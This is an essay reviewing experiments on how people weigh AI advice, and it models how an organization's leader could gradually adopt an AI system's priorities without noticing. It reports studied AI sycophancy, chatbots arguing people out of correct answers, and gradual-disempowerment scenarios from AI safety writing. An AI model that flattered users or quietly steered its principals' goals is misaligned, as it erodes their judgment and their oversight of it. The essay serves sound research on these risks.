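Whether the advisors agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows what participants did when advised by a panel of three. The first two columns cover all cases where they disagreed with the panel's majority, and the last two cover only those where they had been right and the majority wrong.

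| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a two-to-one majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a two-to-one majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting advisor roughly halved the rate at which people gave in. But when a panel of five split three to two, participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their initial ones.

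Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance, but it is partly reasonable, because agreement is evidence. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are all right in 34% of cases and all wrong in about 3%, so a unanimous panel is right about 93% of the time. These advisors, however, had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were likely to share mistakes, and their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisors. AI agents built on one language model are also likely to share mistakes, so a principal who gets the same answer from five of them may have little more evidence than one answer would give.

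### Advisors that hold a conversation

Jones and colleagues found that language models could argue people out of correct answers, but participants earned no money for being right. Two experiments from 2026 combine live conversation with real money, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether talking to an AI system changes what people do.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisors.

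People rated the AI advisor as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

As in Sah and colleagues' study, ratings of the advisor were a poor guide to influence. But the AI's higher ratings may still have affected how persuasive it was. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI and human averages were nearly the same (£36.70 and £35.90), and similar advice would be expected to lead to similar decisions.

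The similar recommendations seem to have come from the conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to what people wanted. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors, which left it little room to change those plans.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that conversation with an AI system changed people's decisions. Their 1,500 participants each worked through ten of 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, chatted with the AI system or didn't, and then made a final choice with real incentives.

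Chats with the AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. This happened even though the AI tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chats would push people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the AI's arguments contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. When they instructed it to be more flattering, the chats no longer significantly narrowed or widened the gap between the two sides.

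The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they measure different things. Suppose one person plans to donate £10 and another £50, but after talking to an AI advisor they donate £20 and £40. Both have changed their minds considerably, but the average donation is still £30. Maier and colleagues mainly compared averages, where changes like these cancel out. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people, which halves in this example. Conlon and Schwardmann also found a significant narrowing in only ten of their 30 tasks, so it is not surprising for a single task to show no effect.

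Decisions about donations are also a poor guide to decisions about facts. People choosing how much to give usually know what they care about, and an advisor cannot prove them wrong. A manager estimating next year's sales can learn more from an advisor and has more reason to defer.

### What remains untested on leaders

The average weight of advice is the laboratory result that generalizes least well. Game-show contestants and British doctors both moved more than halfway toward the advice on average, so the weight of 0.3 that students give to strangers' advice is little basis for predicting how much weight a principal will give to AI advice. The mixture of adopting, ignoring and compromising does hold outside the laboratory, since the game-show contestants did all three. The rise in confidence after AI advice holds too, appearing among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, in most of Tsuchiya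 and Baba's groups, and among the executives, if decimals are a fair measure of confidence.

None of these experiments measured how much weight leaders gave an AI system's advice when deciding about their own organization. The executives came closest, but they made one forecast about a share price and had no staff waiting to act on it. One consultation is also very different from years of working with the same AI systems.

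Being responsible for a decision could make a leader defer to advice more or less. Løhre and Halkjelsvik suspect that some contestants adopted advice to share responsibility for a possible failure, and an AI recommendation on file could offer a director the same protection. But a director who expects to explain a decision to a board or a court might examine the advice more carefully than a student would. An organization could find out which happens by having its leaders record their own estimates before they see the AI's, then comparing how far they move toward the AI's estimates in decisions they will have to defend in public and in ones they won't.

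## When advice becomes the judge's own opinion

If leaders recorded their estimates before and after seeing an AI system's estimate, the records would show how far they moved but not what they believed afterwards. Suppose a director expects a project to take 12 months, sees an AI system's forecast of 18, and signs a plan for 18. The weight of advice is 1 whether the director still believes in 12 months and signed to avoid an argument, changed their mind because of the forecast, or now thinks 18 months was their own idea.

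| What happened | Director's private view now | What the director remembers thinking before | Where the director thinks the figure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the advice while disagreeing | 12 months | 12 months | The AI system |
| Changed their mind | 18 months | 12 months | The AI system |
| Forgot the source | 18 months | 18 months, or not sure | Their own judgment |

The difference matters if the AI system later turns out to be unreliable. A director who never agreed can go back to 12 months, and one who knows that the forecast changed their mind can reconsider. A director who has forgotten the source has no reason to connect the system's failure with the 18-month figure.

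Standard judge-advisor experiments can't distinguish these cases. The judges are usually anonymous and often earn money for accuracy, so they have little reason to enter an answer they don't believe. The experiment also ends before they have time to forget much.

### Seeing the advice first

A director who reads the AI system's forecast before thinking about the project has no earlier opinion to give up or misremember. Two sets of experiments seem to have conflicting results about what people do in this situation.

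Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. In the first study, with 67 students, about half saw each food's name, gave their own estimate and then saw five other people's. The other students were "blindfolded", meaning they saw a letter instead of the name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

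The students who knew the food kept their own estimate 52.5% of the time. On average, their final answers were 27 calories from their own first estimate and about 100 from each of the other estimates. The blindfolded students' answers were between 84 and 91 calories from each of the six estimates, so they weighted the estimates fairly evenly. They were also less confident but more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food. A second study dropped the written initial estimate, and the students who knew the food still did worse by 10 calories, so being able to form an opinion was enough to make the weighting uneven.

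Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who see advice first tend to move away from it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of their five studies. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half guessed, saw advice and could then revise their guess, while the other half saw the advice before the photograph. The advice was the median of many earlier guesses, though participants thought it was one person's answer. People who saw it first had less confidence in it, and fewer of them gave an answer close to it. In another study, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for more cues.

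The blindfolded students had only other people's opinions to go on, whereas Rader and colleagues' participants saw the photograph after the advice and could check the advice against it. Someone who reads "40" and then looks at a face will probably wonder whether 40 is too high or too low, and adjust it.

Like Rader and colleagues' advice-first group, to which they were nearly equivalent, some students in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's second study knew the food and saw the advice before giving any answer. These students' answers differed from the average of the advice by 69 calories, compared with 43 for the blindfolded students. So the two sets of results are compatible. People who see advice first follow it closely when they have no other information, but otherwise use it as a starting point.

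Starting from the advice and adjusting it also explains how people responded to bad advice. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some participants read bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Participants who saw advice before the photograph moved away from good advice and not far enough from bad advice, and in both cases they were less accurate than people who had guessed before seeing the advice. Advice in either order still led to more accurate guesses than no advice.

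Rader and colleagues recommend forming an opinion before seeing advice, while Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel recommend suspending judgment until afterwards. The better approach probably depends on how many independent opinions are available. In the calorie task, adding a second estimate to a single one reduced the average error from 91 calories to 74, while adding a sixth to an average of five reduced it only from 59 to 55. The judge's own opinion is therefore half of the available information when there is one advisor, but adds very little when there are five. A principal with one AI advisor could lose more accuracy by not forming an opinion first than a principal with several advisors.

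People may also overrate what they add to advice. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third study, 46 students estimated the calories in foods from advice alone, without knowing what the foods were. They then learned each food's name and could revise their estimate. They changed about 80% of their estimates, and their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but they became no more accurate, with an average error of 64 calories before revising and 66 after.

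### Swapping the judge's answer with the advice

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested what people do when they mistake another answer for their own and then receive their real answer as advice. American online workers estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then immediately went through the countries again. For each country, they saw their earlier answer and one supposedly from another participant, and they could revise their estimate.

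For one or two countries, the researchers secretly changed the labels. A participant who had answered 72 years for Brazil might see 67 labelled as their own answer and 72 as the other participant's. If people favour their own answers because they know the reasons for them, they should now favour the "advice", since their reasons support that number.

At the end, the researchers described the trick to participants and asked whether they had noticed it. The table shows the share who said yes and the average weights of advice among those who said no.

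| Experiment | Participants | Said they noticed | Weight on real advice | Weight on their own answer, labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented number labelled as theirs | 99 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. Their answer for another country labelled as theirs | 100 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. Same, with both numbers lowered by one year | 50 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. Swapped answers, with instructions to answer quickly | 50 | 26% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

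In all four experiments, participants who did not notice the swap gave their real earlier answer a weight well below 0.5. At the average weight from the first experiment, the participant in the Brazil example would settle on about 69 years, closer to the invented 67 than to their real answer of 72.

Participants did give their real answer somewhat more weight than real advice, though the difference was not significant in the fourth experiment. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to repetition, since people tend to find statements truer when they have seen them before. In the first experiment, participants had already entered the number labelled as advice but had never seen the invented one. In the second, they had entered both numbers before, and the weight on their real answer fell from 0.39 to 0.26. If repetition has this effect, an AI system's estimate could gain weight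 by appearing in one report after another, although the experiments didn't repeat anyone else's advice.

Participants probably didn't care much about their answers, which they had given minutes earlier in a six-minute task that paid 50 cents. The weights leave out everyone who said they had noticed the swap, which may remove the people with the firmest opinions. It probably removes others too, since most of those who said they had noticed couldn't identify the country. A director would be much more likely to notice a swapped position on a merger. But Trouche and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same kind of trick, including a survey about moral questions, in which people defended the opposite of an opinion they had stated minutes earlier.

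*Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts* (Harvey and Harries, 2004) had already varied whether an answer was the judge's own and whether it was labeled as such. As Trouche and colleagues describe the experiment, judges combined forecasts from four advisors. One of the four forecasts was either the judge's own earlier forecast or another person's, and the experimenters labeled it as one or the other, truthfully or not. Judges gave this forecast less weight only when it both came from someone else and was labeled that way. Unlike in Trouche and colleagues' later work, judges never had to choose between their own answer and one merely labeled as their own.

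Jaquiery credits Soll and Mannes with a secret swap like this one, but Trouche and colleagues describe that experiment differently. They say that Soll and Mannes removed the cues judges had used to make their estimates, and that the judges still favoured their own estimates.

In these results, judges seem to defend whichever opinion they believe is theirs. People usually think of discounting as a defence against outside influence, but it can also protect an outside view that a judge has mistaken for their own, even against other people who hold the judge's original opinion.

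Suppose a principal estimates that a project will cost $100 million, and an AI system estimates $150 million. If the principal gives the advice a weight of 0.3, they will settle on $115 million. Now suppose instead that the principal has forgotten that the $150 million figure came from the AI system and thinks of it as their own, and an independent auditor estimates $100 million. With the same weight of 0.3 on advice, the principal will settle on $135 million, because the AI system's figure now gets 70% of the weight instead of 30%.

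The researchers in these experiments created the mistake by changing a label. Nobody adopted an advisor's opinion and later defended it, so the example is an inference about what would happen if people made the same mistake on their own.

### Remembering the earlier estimate

People would make that mistake more easily if they forgot what they used to think. Psychologists have studied such forgetting as part of hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how something would turn out. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) list memory distortion as one of three aspects of the bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) describes the classic experiment, in which Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were before US President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union. After the trip, people who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Chairman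 Mao recalled having thought it likely.

Those participants had learned what happened. Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, tested whether advice alone has the same effect. Canadian students (176 in total) answered 24 estimation questions, then answered them again after seeing an advisor's estimates. Finally, they were unexpectedly asked to recall their first answers. For half the students, the screen with the advice also showed their first answer.

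Students who had rejected the advice usually remembered their first answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that Schweickart's statistical model implies for a typical student and question when students knew nothing about the advisor's quality.

| What the student did with the advice | Saw only the advice | Also saw their first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it | 90% | 89% |
| Compromised | 60% | 76% |
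| Adopted it | 54% | 80% |

When students who had used the advice misremembered their first answer, their errors tended toward the advice. Students who had rejected it showed little sign of this bias. Schweickart concludes that advice changes what people know only if they actively use it.

Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A student who rejects advice enters the same number twice, which makes it easier to remember. A student who confuses their first answer with their second will still get the memory test right if they rejected the advice, but will err toward the advice if they used it. Students also chose how to respond to each piece of advice, and they may have been more likely to remember the answers they were sure of, and less likely to change them. The test also came soon after the advice, though Schweickart reports that preliminary data with a 30-minute delay showed the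 same pattern.

Seeing their own first answer also affects how much weight people give advice. In another of Schweickart's experiments, students estimated the populations of countries, saw advice for some of them and then estimated again. The median weight of advice was about 0.25 when the screen showed only their first estimate during the final round, and about 0.77 when it showed only the advice. Showing or hiding the first estimate had a much smaller effect in the experiment with the memory test. Still, the usual finding that people discount advice may depend partly on experimenters reminding them of their first answer, which few organizations do.

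### Remembering which ideas came from AI

Someone can remember their old opinion and still be wrong about where the new one came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people in the US and UK for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants got half the ideas and half the sentences from a chatbot and produced the rest alone. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said whether each idea and its wording were their own or came with AI support.

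| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

The second row is the most relevant to a principal. People mistook the AI's idea for their own about 60% of the time when they had written the sentence themselves, and about 20% of the time when the AI had also supplied the sentence. A director who asks an AI system for a proposal and then writes the board memo is in a similar position to the people who wrote their own sentences.

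People's confidence about the source in the second row averaged 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses. The test showed only the sentence, so participants who couldn't remember where an idea came from could still recognize their own writing and assume the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people truly remembered the source of an idea in only 39% of the cases where they recognized the item. Guessing from the sentence would also explain why people often credited the AI with their own idea when it had written the sentence.

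Participants produced 40 ideas in just over an hour and had no reason to care about any of them. Many were generic, such as promoting eco-friendly materials, so people might easily have thought of them without help. The experiment measured whether people remembered the source of an idea, not whether they believed in the idea or would defend it.

### Misjudging one's own influence

People may also misjudge the influence of advice they received minutes earlier. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested this with the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In one version, the participant can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against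 it, so the researchers could show participants real advice on either side, attributed to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

The advice had a large effect. In the bridge version, 63% of people who received advice from ChatGPT in favor of pushing the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those who received advice against it. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Only 67% thought the same was true of the other participants.

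The 80% doesn't by itself prove that people were wrong about themselves. The gap between 63% and 25% could arise if the advice changed only 19% of judgments on average across the two groups, so most people could truthfully say that it hadn't affected them. Better evidence comes from the answers people said they would have given without advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so these answers should have been about the same in both groups, but they still differed significantly in the direction of the advice.

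This evidence has a weakness too. Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, leaving out everyone who later misidentified the advisor or the advice. People may remember advice better when they already agree with it. If so, each group would contain too many people who had already agreed with its advice, and they would be right to say that it hadn't influenced them. Recording everyone's opinion before the advice, as in a judge-advisor experiment, would have avoided this problem.

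A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested whether people had found ChatGPT's arguments convincing. It gave 1,269 people the bridge problem with either the full advice or only the recommendation. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advisor and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
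|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The argument made the advice seem more plausible but did not make it more influential. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take any advice as a way out of an unpleasant dilemma and justify it to themselves afterwards. They point out that, compared with people who followed the moral advisor, those who followed ChatGPT considered their advisor less of a moral authority but rated the identical advice as more plausible. Perhaps, without an authority to rely on, they told themselves that the advice made sense.

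Alternatively, people may have expected little of a chatbot in 2023 and been impressed when it gave a sensible answer. Krügel and colleagues dismiss the idea that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice more plausible, arguing that this could happen only if random assignment had failed. But a label can change how plausible the same words seem even when random assignment works.

The arguments were also only a few sentences long, and the question has no agreed answer, so a long analysis of a business decision might well have more influence than a bare recommendation. But if people sometimes find their reasons after they decide, a principal's ability to give reasons for a decision is weak evidence that those reasons led to it.

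### Lasting changes in goals

None of these experiments shows that advice permanently changes what people want. Most of them measured estimates of facts, such as calories or life expectancy, within a single session. Zindulka and colleagues waited a week but tested only memory. Krügel and colleagues came closest to testing people's values, but they asked only once, about an imaginary emergency. The people who endorsed pushing the stranger may have come to value lives differently, or they may have just accepted an answer to a hard question.

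A goal can change even if no single piece of advice has much effect. The director of a charity might start out wanting to reach the poorest families and, after years of AI-written plans, come to want to help as many people as possible. The director may have good reasons for this, so the change alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

To test whether AI advice causes such changes, researchers could ask directors to write down their priorities and then randomly assign them AI systems that favour different priorities. Months later, with the systems switched off, they could ask the directors what their priorities are now, what they used to be, and where any new ones came from. Comparing these answers with the written record would show which directors had changed their minds without knowing it.

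## What the findings predict about a principal who directs an AI organization

Researchers have not yet followed a principal through months of AI advice, so the experiments can support only a prediction. The most worrying one is that a principal could gradually come to share an AI organization's views even though no single recommendation had much effect. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each recommendation moves the principal part of the way toward it.
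2. The weight that the principal gives the advice does not fall over time.
3. The principal's revised view is the starting point for the next round.
4. Nothing pulls the principal back toward their original view.

If all four are true, the principal's views converge on the organization's. The principal still signs every decision and sincerely agrees with nearly all of them.

Suppose a charity's director wants to spend 60% of the budget on the poorest districts, while every plan from the charity's AI system would spend 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the director gives each plan a weight of w, a share 1 − w of the gap remains after one round, and (1 − w)^n remains after n rounds.

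| Rounds of advice | Gap left at w = 0.39 | Director's target | Gap left at w = 0.2 | Director's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 41% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 29% | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 11% | 15% |

The weight of 0.39 is the average from Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, and 0.2 stands for a more sceptical director. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because its weights come from people who mostly revised an estimate once and it assumes that all the premises are true.

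### Each recommendation moves the principal part of the way

This premise has the most evidence, but the evidence is about averages. Many people in these experiments either ignore a piece of advice or adopt it entirely, and an average of 0.39 doesn't show whether the same people do so every time.

If each director in a large group has a 39% chance of adopting any given plan and otherwise ignores it, 92% will have adopted the AI system's view at least once after five plans, and they then have no gap left to close. If instead 39% of directors always adopt and the rest always ignore, the average weight in the first round is the same, but 61% of directors will never move. Real people fall between these cases, since compromise is the most common response and individuals differ a great deal. The argument therefore applies to some principals much more than to others.

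A more serious objection is that most of the experiments measured estimates of facts, whereas a budget target also expresses a goal. Researchers often leave goals out deliberately. In *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015), Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues rejected political and religious questions because they wanted to pay participants for accuracy, which requires a correct answer.

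Persuasion research fills part of this gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first study, AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, while elite debaters moved them 8 points further. For someone who starts at 50, a shift of 13 points toward full agreement corresponds to a weight of 0.26. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

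Policy opinions depend on both facts and values, so these shifts don't prove that anyone's basic goals changed. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which an organization's own system may have no reason to do. But the results are good evidence that AI advice affects more than trivial matters. In experiments by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice also strongly affected judgments about sacrificing one person to save five.

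How much people defer also depends on the form of the advice. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as a human debater's, it lost its whole advantage over coached debaters. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model persuaded 42% of participants to adopt its answer, while a one-line message stating the answer persuaded 17%. A principal who discusses long briefings with an AI system may therefore shift further toward its advice than one who receives only its conclusions.

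### The weight does not fall over time

There is good evidence against this premise when the advice concerns the same question each time. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues put 861 online participants in groups of six and had them estimate the proportion of a colour in a picture or the number of objects in it. Participants first answered alone, then twice saw the other five answers and revised their own. In the counting task, the median weight they gave the group's average fell from 0.34 in the first revision to 0.18 in the second. In the colour task, it fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

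If the charity director's weight on advice started at 0.34, fell to 0.18 and kept falling in the same proportion, it would shrink too quickly for the director ever to reach the AI system's target. The director's own target would level off at 32%, about 56% of the way there. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues make a similar point about groups, which may never reach consensus if influence keeps weakening at this rate. They observed only two revisions, however, so nobody knows whether influence does keep weakening this way.

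People are right to give repeated advice less weight. Suppose a judge and an advisor make independent errors, each with a variance of 100. Averaging their estimates once reduces the variance to 50. If the advisor repeats the same estimate and the judge averages again, the advice makes up three quarters of the judge's answer and the variance rises to 62.5, because the judge has counted the same evidence twice.

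A principal rarely hears the same recommendation in the same words. An AI system may support one priority with a cost analysis in March, a staffing plan in May and a forecast in July. Each document may contain some new evidence or repeat the same assumptions. A principal who can't tell which has no good way to decide how quickly to reduce the weight given to each successive document.

When people consult the same advisor on different questions, how its influence changes depends on whether they get feedback. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment got feedback. Among those who disagreed with the model, the share it persuaded rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the model's influence did not change systematically, whatever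 its accuracy.

Errors can therefore reduce the system's influence, as Dietvorst and colleagues found in their studies of algorithm aversion, but only if the principal can see them. A director finds out fairly soon whether a forecast of next month's donations was accurate. But no outcome will ever show that 10% was the wrong share for the poorest districts, so errors about priorities would be the least likely to reduce the system's influence.

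People seem to become slightly more willing to follow AI advice over five days of use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. With each session, participants reported following more of its advice and found it more competent and useful. The increase in uptake was very small (d = 0.08 per session) and self-reported, and the study had no comparison group without an AI system. Still, it found no sign that people become more guarded with familiarity.

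### The revised view becomes the next starting point

If the director returned to 60% before every plan, the AI system would move the director toward its view each time, but the change would never last. Some direct evidence supports the premise that views carry over from one plan to the next.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. Participants first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 50% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change theirs. The system had learned from slightly biased human answers to answer "more sad" about 65% of the time.

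Participants changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the AI system disagreed. More importantly, their initial answers, given before they saw the system's, began to resemble its answers. They initially said "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials with the AI system and 61% in the last, which closed about three quarters of the gap between their original rate and the system's. A group that instead saw other people's answers, which were less biased, showed no such increase.

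The students Schultze and colleagues studied absorbed little from bad advisors, but those advisors were often very wrong. A modest, consistent bias could be the easiest kind to absorb, because people can't easily tell that a system calls faces sad 65% of the time instead of 50%.

The objection to applying this to a principal is that the experiments repeated one kind of question. A director who has just accepted an AI system's view about closing a clinic does not gain a revised estimate to start from when considering a pay dispute. The arithmetic above assumes that every plan shifts the same number. Wisdom-of-crowds models make the same simplification. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version in which people enter each discussion with the opinion they held at the end of the last one.

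Even decisions as different as the clinic and the pay dispute might both involve a choice between saving money now and keeping experienced staff. If the AI system always favors saving money, the director could pick up that tendency, as Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a tendency to see sadness in faces. But this inference extends a finding about half-second judgments to deliberate decisions about an organization, and researchers have not tested it.

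This premise also depends on memory, because the director can go back to 60% only by remembering it. Results from Schweickart and from Trouche and colleagues suggest that a director could forget the 60% and defend 30% as their own figure.

### Nothing pulls the principal back

This premise is probably false as stated. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers contacted people again a month after a conversation in which a language model had argued for a political position. More than half of the immediate effect had disappeared, but between 36% and 42% remained.

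The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard account of how opinions spread through groups, includes this kind of pull. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains that in this model each person has a fixed innate opinion and expresses a mixture of that opinion and what they hear from others. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports Friedkin and Bullo's assessment that this is the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people.

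For a principal with one advisor, the idea can be written as

p′ = w·a + (1 − w)·[(1 − s)·p + s·p0]

Here p0 is the principal's original view, p is their view after the last briefing, a is the AI system's next piece of advice and p′ is their view after the next briefing. Between briefings, the principal drifts a share s of the way back to their original view. The next briefing then moves them a share w of the way from there toward the AI system's advice.

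To find where this process ends, count the original view as 0 and the advice as 1. The principal stops changing when p′ equals p, which gives p = w + (1 − w)(1 − s)p, and therefore

p = w / (w + s − ws)

With w = 0.39 and s = 0.2, the principal settles about 76% of the way to the advice. The charity director would end each briefing wanting to spend 22% of the budget on the poorest districts, then drift back to about 30% before the next. Even a fairly strong pull toward the original target leaves the director much closer to the AI system's target.

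The persuasion data give a rough idea of a realistic s. If a change fades at a steady rate and 40% of it remains after a month, people move back toward their original view by about 3% of the change in a day, 19% in a week and 60% in a month. How far the principal finally moves therefore depends heavily on how often the AI system gives advice. The table also includes a case in which changes fade much faster, and it keeps w at 0.39 throughout.

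| Frequency of briefings | Final position if 40% of a change lasts a month | Final position if only 15% lasts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 52% of the way | 43% of the way |
| Weekly | 77% of the way | 64% of the way |
| Daily | 96% of the way | 91% of the way |

These figures assume that the weight stays at 0.39 however often the advice is repeated, and a person who hears the same case every day would surely come to give it less. They still show that although the effect of a single conversation fades, this does little to protect someone who has another conversation the next morning.

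The model also assumes that the principal's original view stays fixed. Suppose instead that, after each weekly briefing, their memory of what they originally wanted moves 5% of the way toward what they now want. After a year, their current view will be 96% of the way to the advice instead of 76%, and the view they remember starting with will have moved 86% of the way. Misremembering the original view therefore weakens its pull, which would otherwise limit the AI system's influence.

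Other people can also bring a principal back to the original priorities. A board, a union or a rival adviser may keep arguing for them, and the charity director will meet families from the poorest districts. These people have less influence if they use the same AI system or if the principal stops consulting them. After five days of AI advice, two of the three groups in Akbulut and colleagues' study felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which people keep some attachment to their innate opinions but AI alters some of the opinions they express to each other. In the simulation, the group's average opinion still shifts toward the AI's bias in the long run.

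### When convergence would be an improvement

These findings don't show that convergence is bad. A principal who moves only 39% of the way toward the forecasts of a much more accurate AI system makes worse decisions than necessary. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) notes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, and examines when it is rational to defer to them. It proposes basing that decision on the total evidence, and says that blind deference could leave people relying on systems with hidden errors.

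Recommendations are difficult for a principal because they combine forecasts with priorities. Suppose that 20 of the 50 points between the charity director and the AI system exist because the system knows more about what spending in the poorest districts achieves, and the other 30 because it gives the people there less priority than the director does. A director who learned all the facts and kept their own priorities would choose 40%. At a weight of 0.39, the director happens to reach that figure after the first plan. After the fifth, the director is at 14%. The system's greater accuracy can justify the first 20 points of that movement, but in the other 26 the director has given up their own priorities.

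*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which treats this problem formally, cites a result that, under standard conditions, someone who adopts an expert's probabilities on learning them would also willingly let that expert decide. But it notes that theories of delegation usually assume the principal knows how the agent is biased, which is unrealistic for AI systems. An agent that forecasts very well can still choose badly for a principal whose priorities it doesn't share.

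A good reason for deferring to an advisor should not apply when the advisor is bad. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study followed a model that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right. People who respond to both advisors in the same way may be right to defer to one of them only by luck.

### AI safety writing on deference

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without a sudden AI takeover. In one of its scenarios, politicians still formally make the decisions but increasingly look to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Officials may need more AI to review an AI system's decision. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose out to competitors that don't.

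Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require anyone's views to converge with the AI system's. A politician could privately disagree with the system and still follow it because the consequences of ignoring it are too serious. In judge-advisor terms, this politician has a high weight of advice and an unchanged opinion. If the politician gradually adopted the system's views, that would add a different problem, because they would no longer see anything to resist. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this point in their chapter on culture, where they note that culture both shapes and reflects what people want.

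Other papers describe the loss of resistance more explicitly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will hand over more and more decisions until deciding for themselves seems illogical, because they would only get worse results. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, describes one in which AI systems run society and people never challenge them. That lack of any challenge is a strong assumption, which the experiments support where people can't check the advice, but much less where errors are visible.

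Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that organizations may have to defer to AI systems, because avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive as the systems improve. It considers an extreme case in which AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the systems must not scheme against people and must have good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent. Humans should keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

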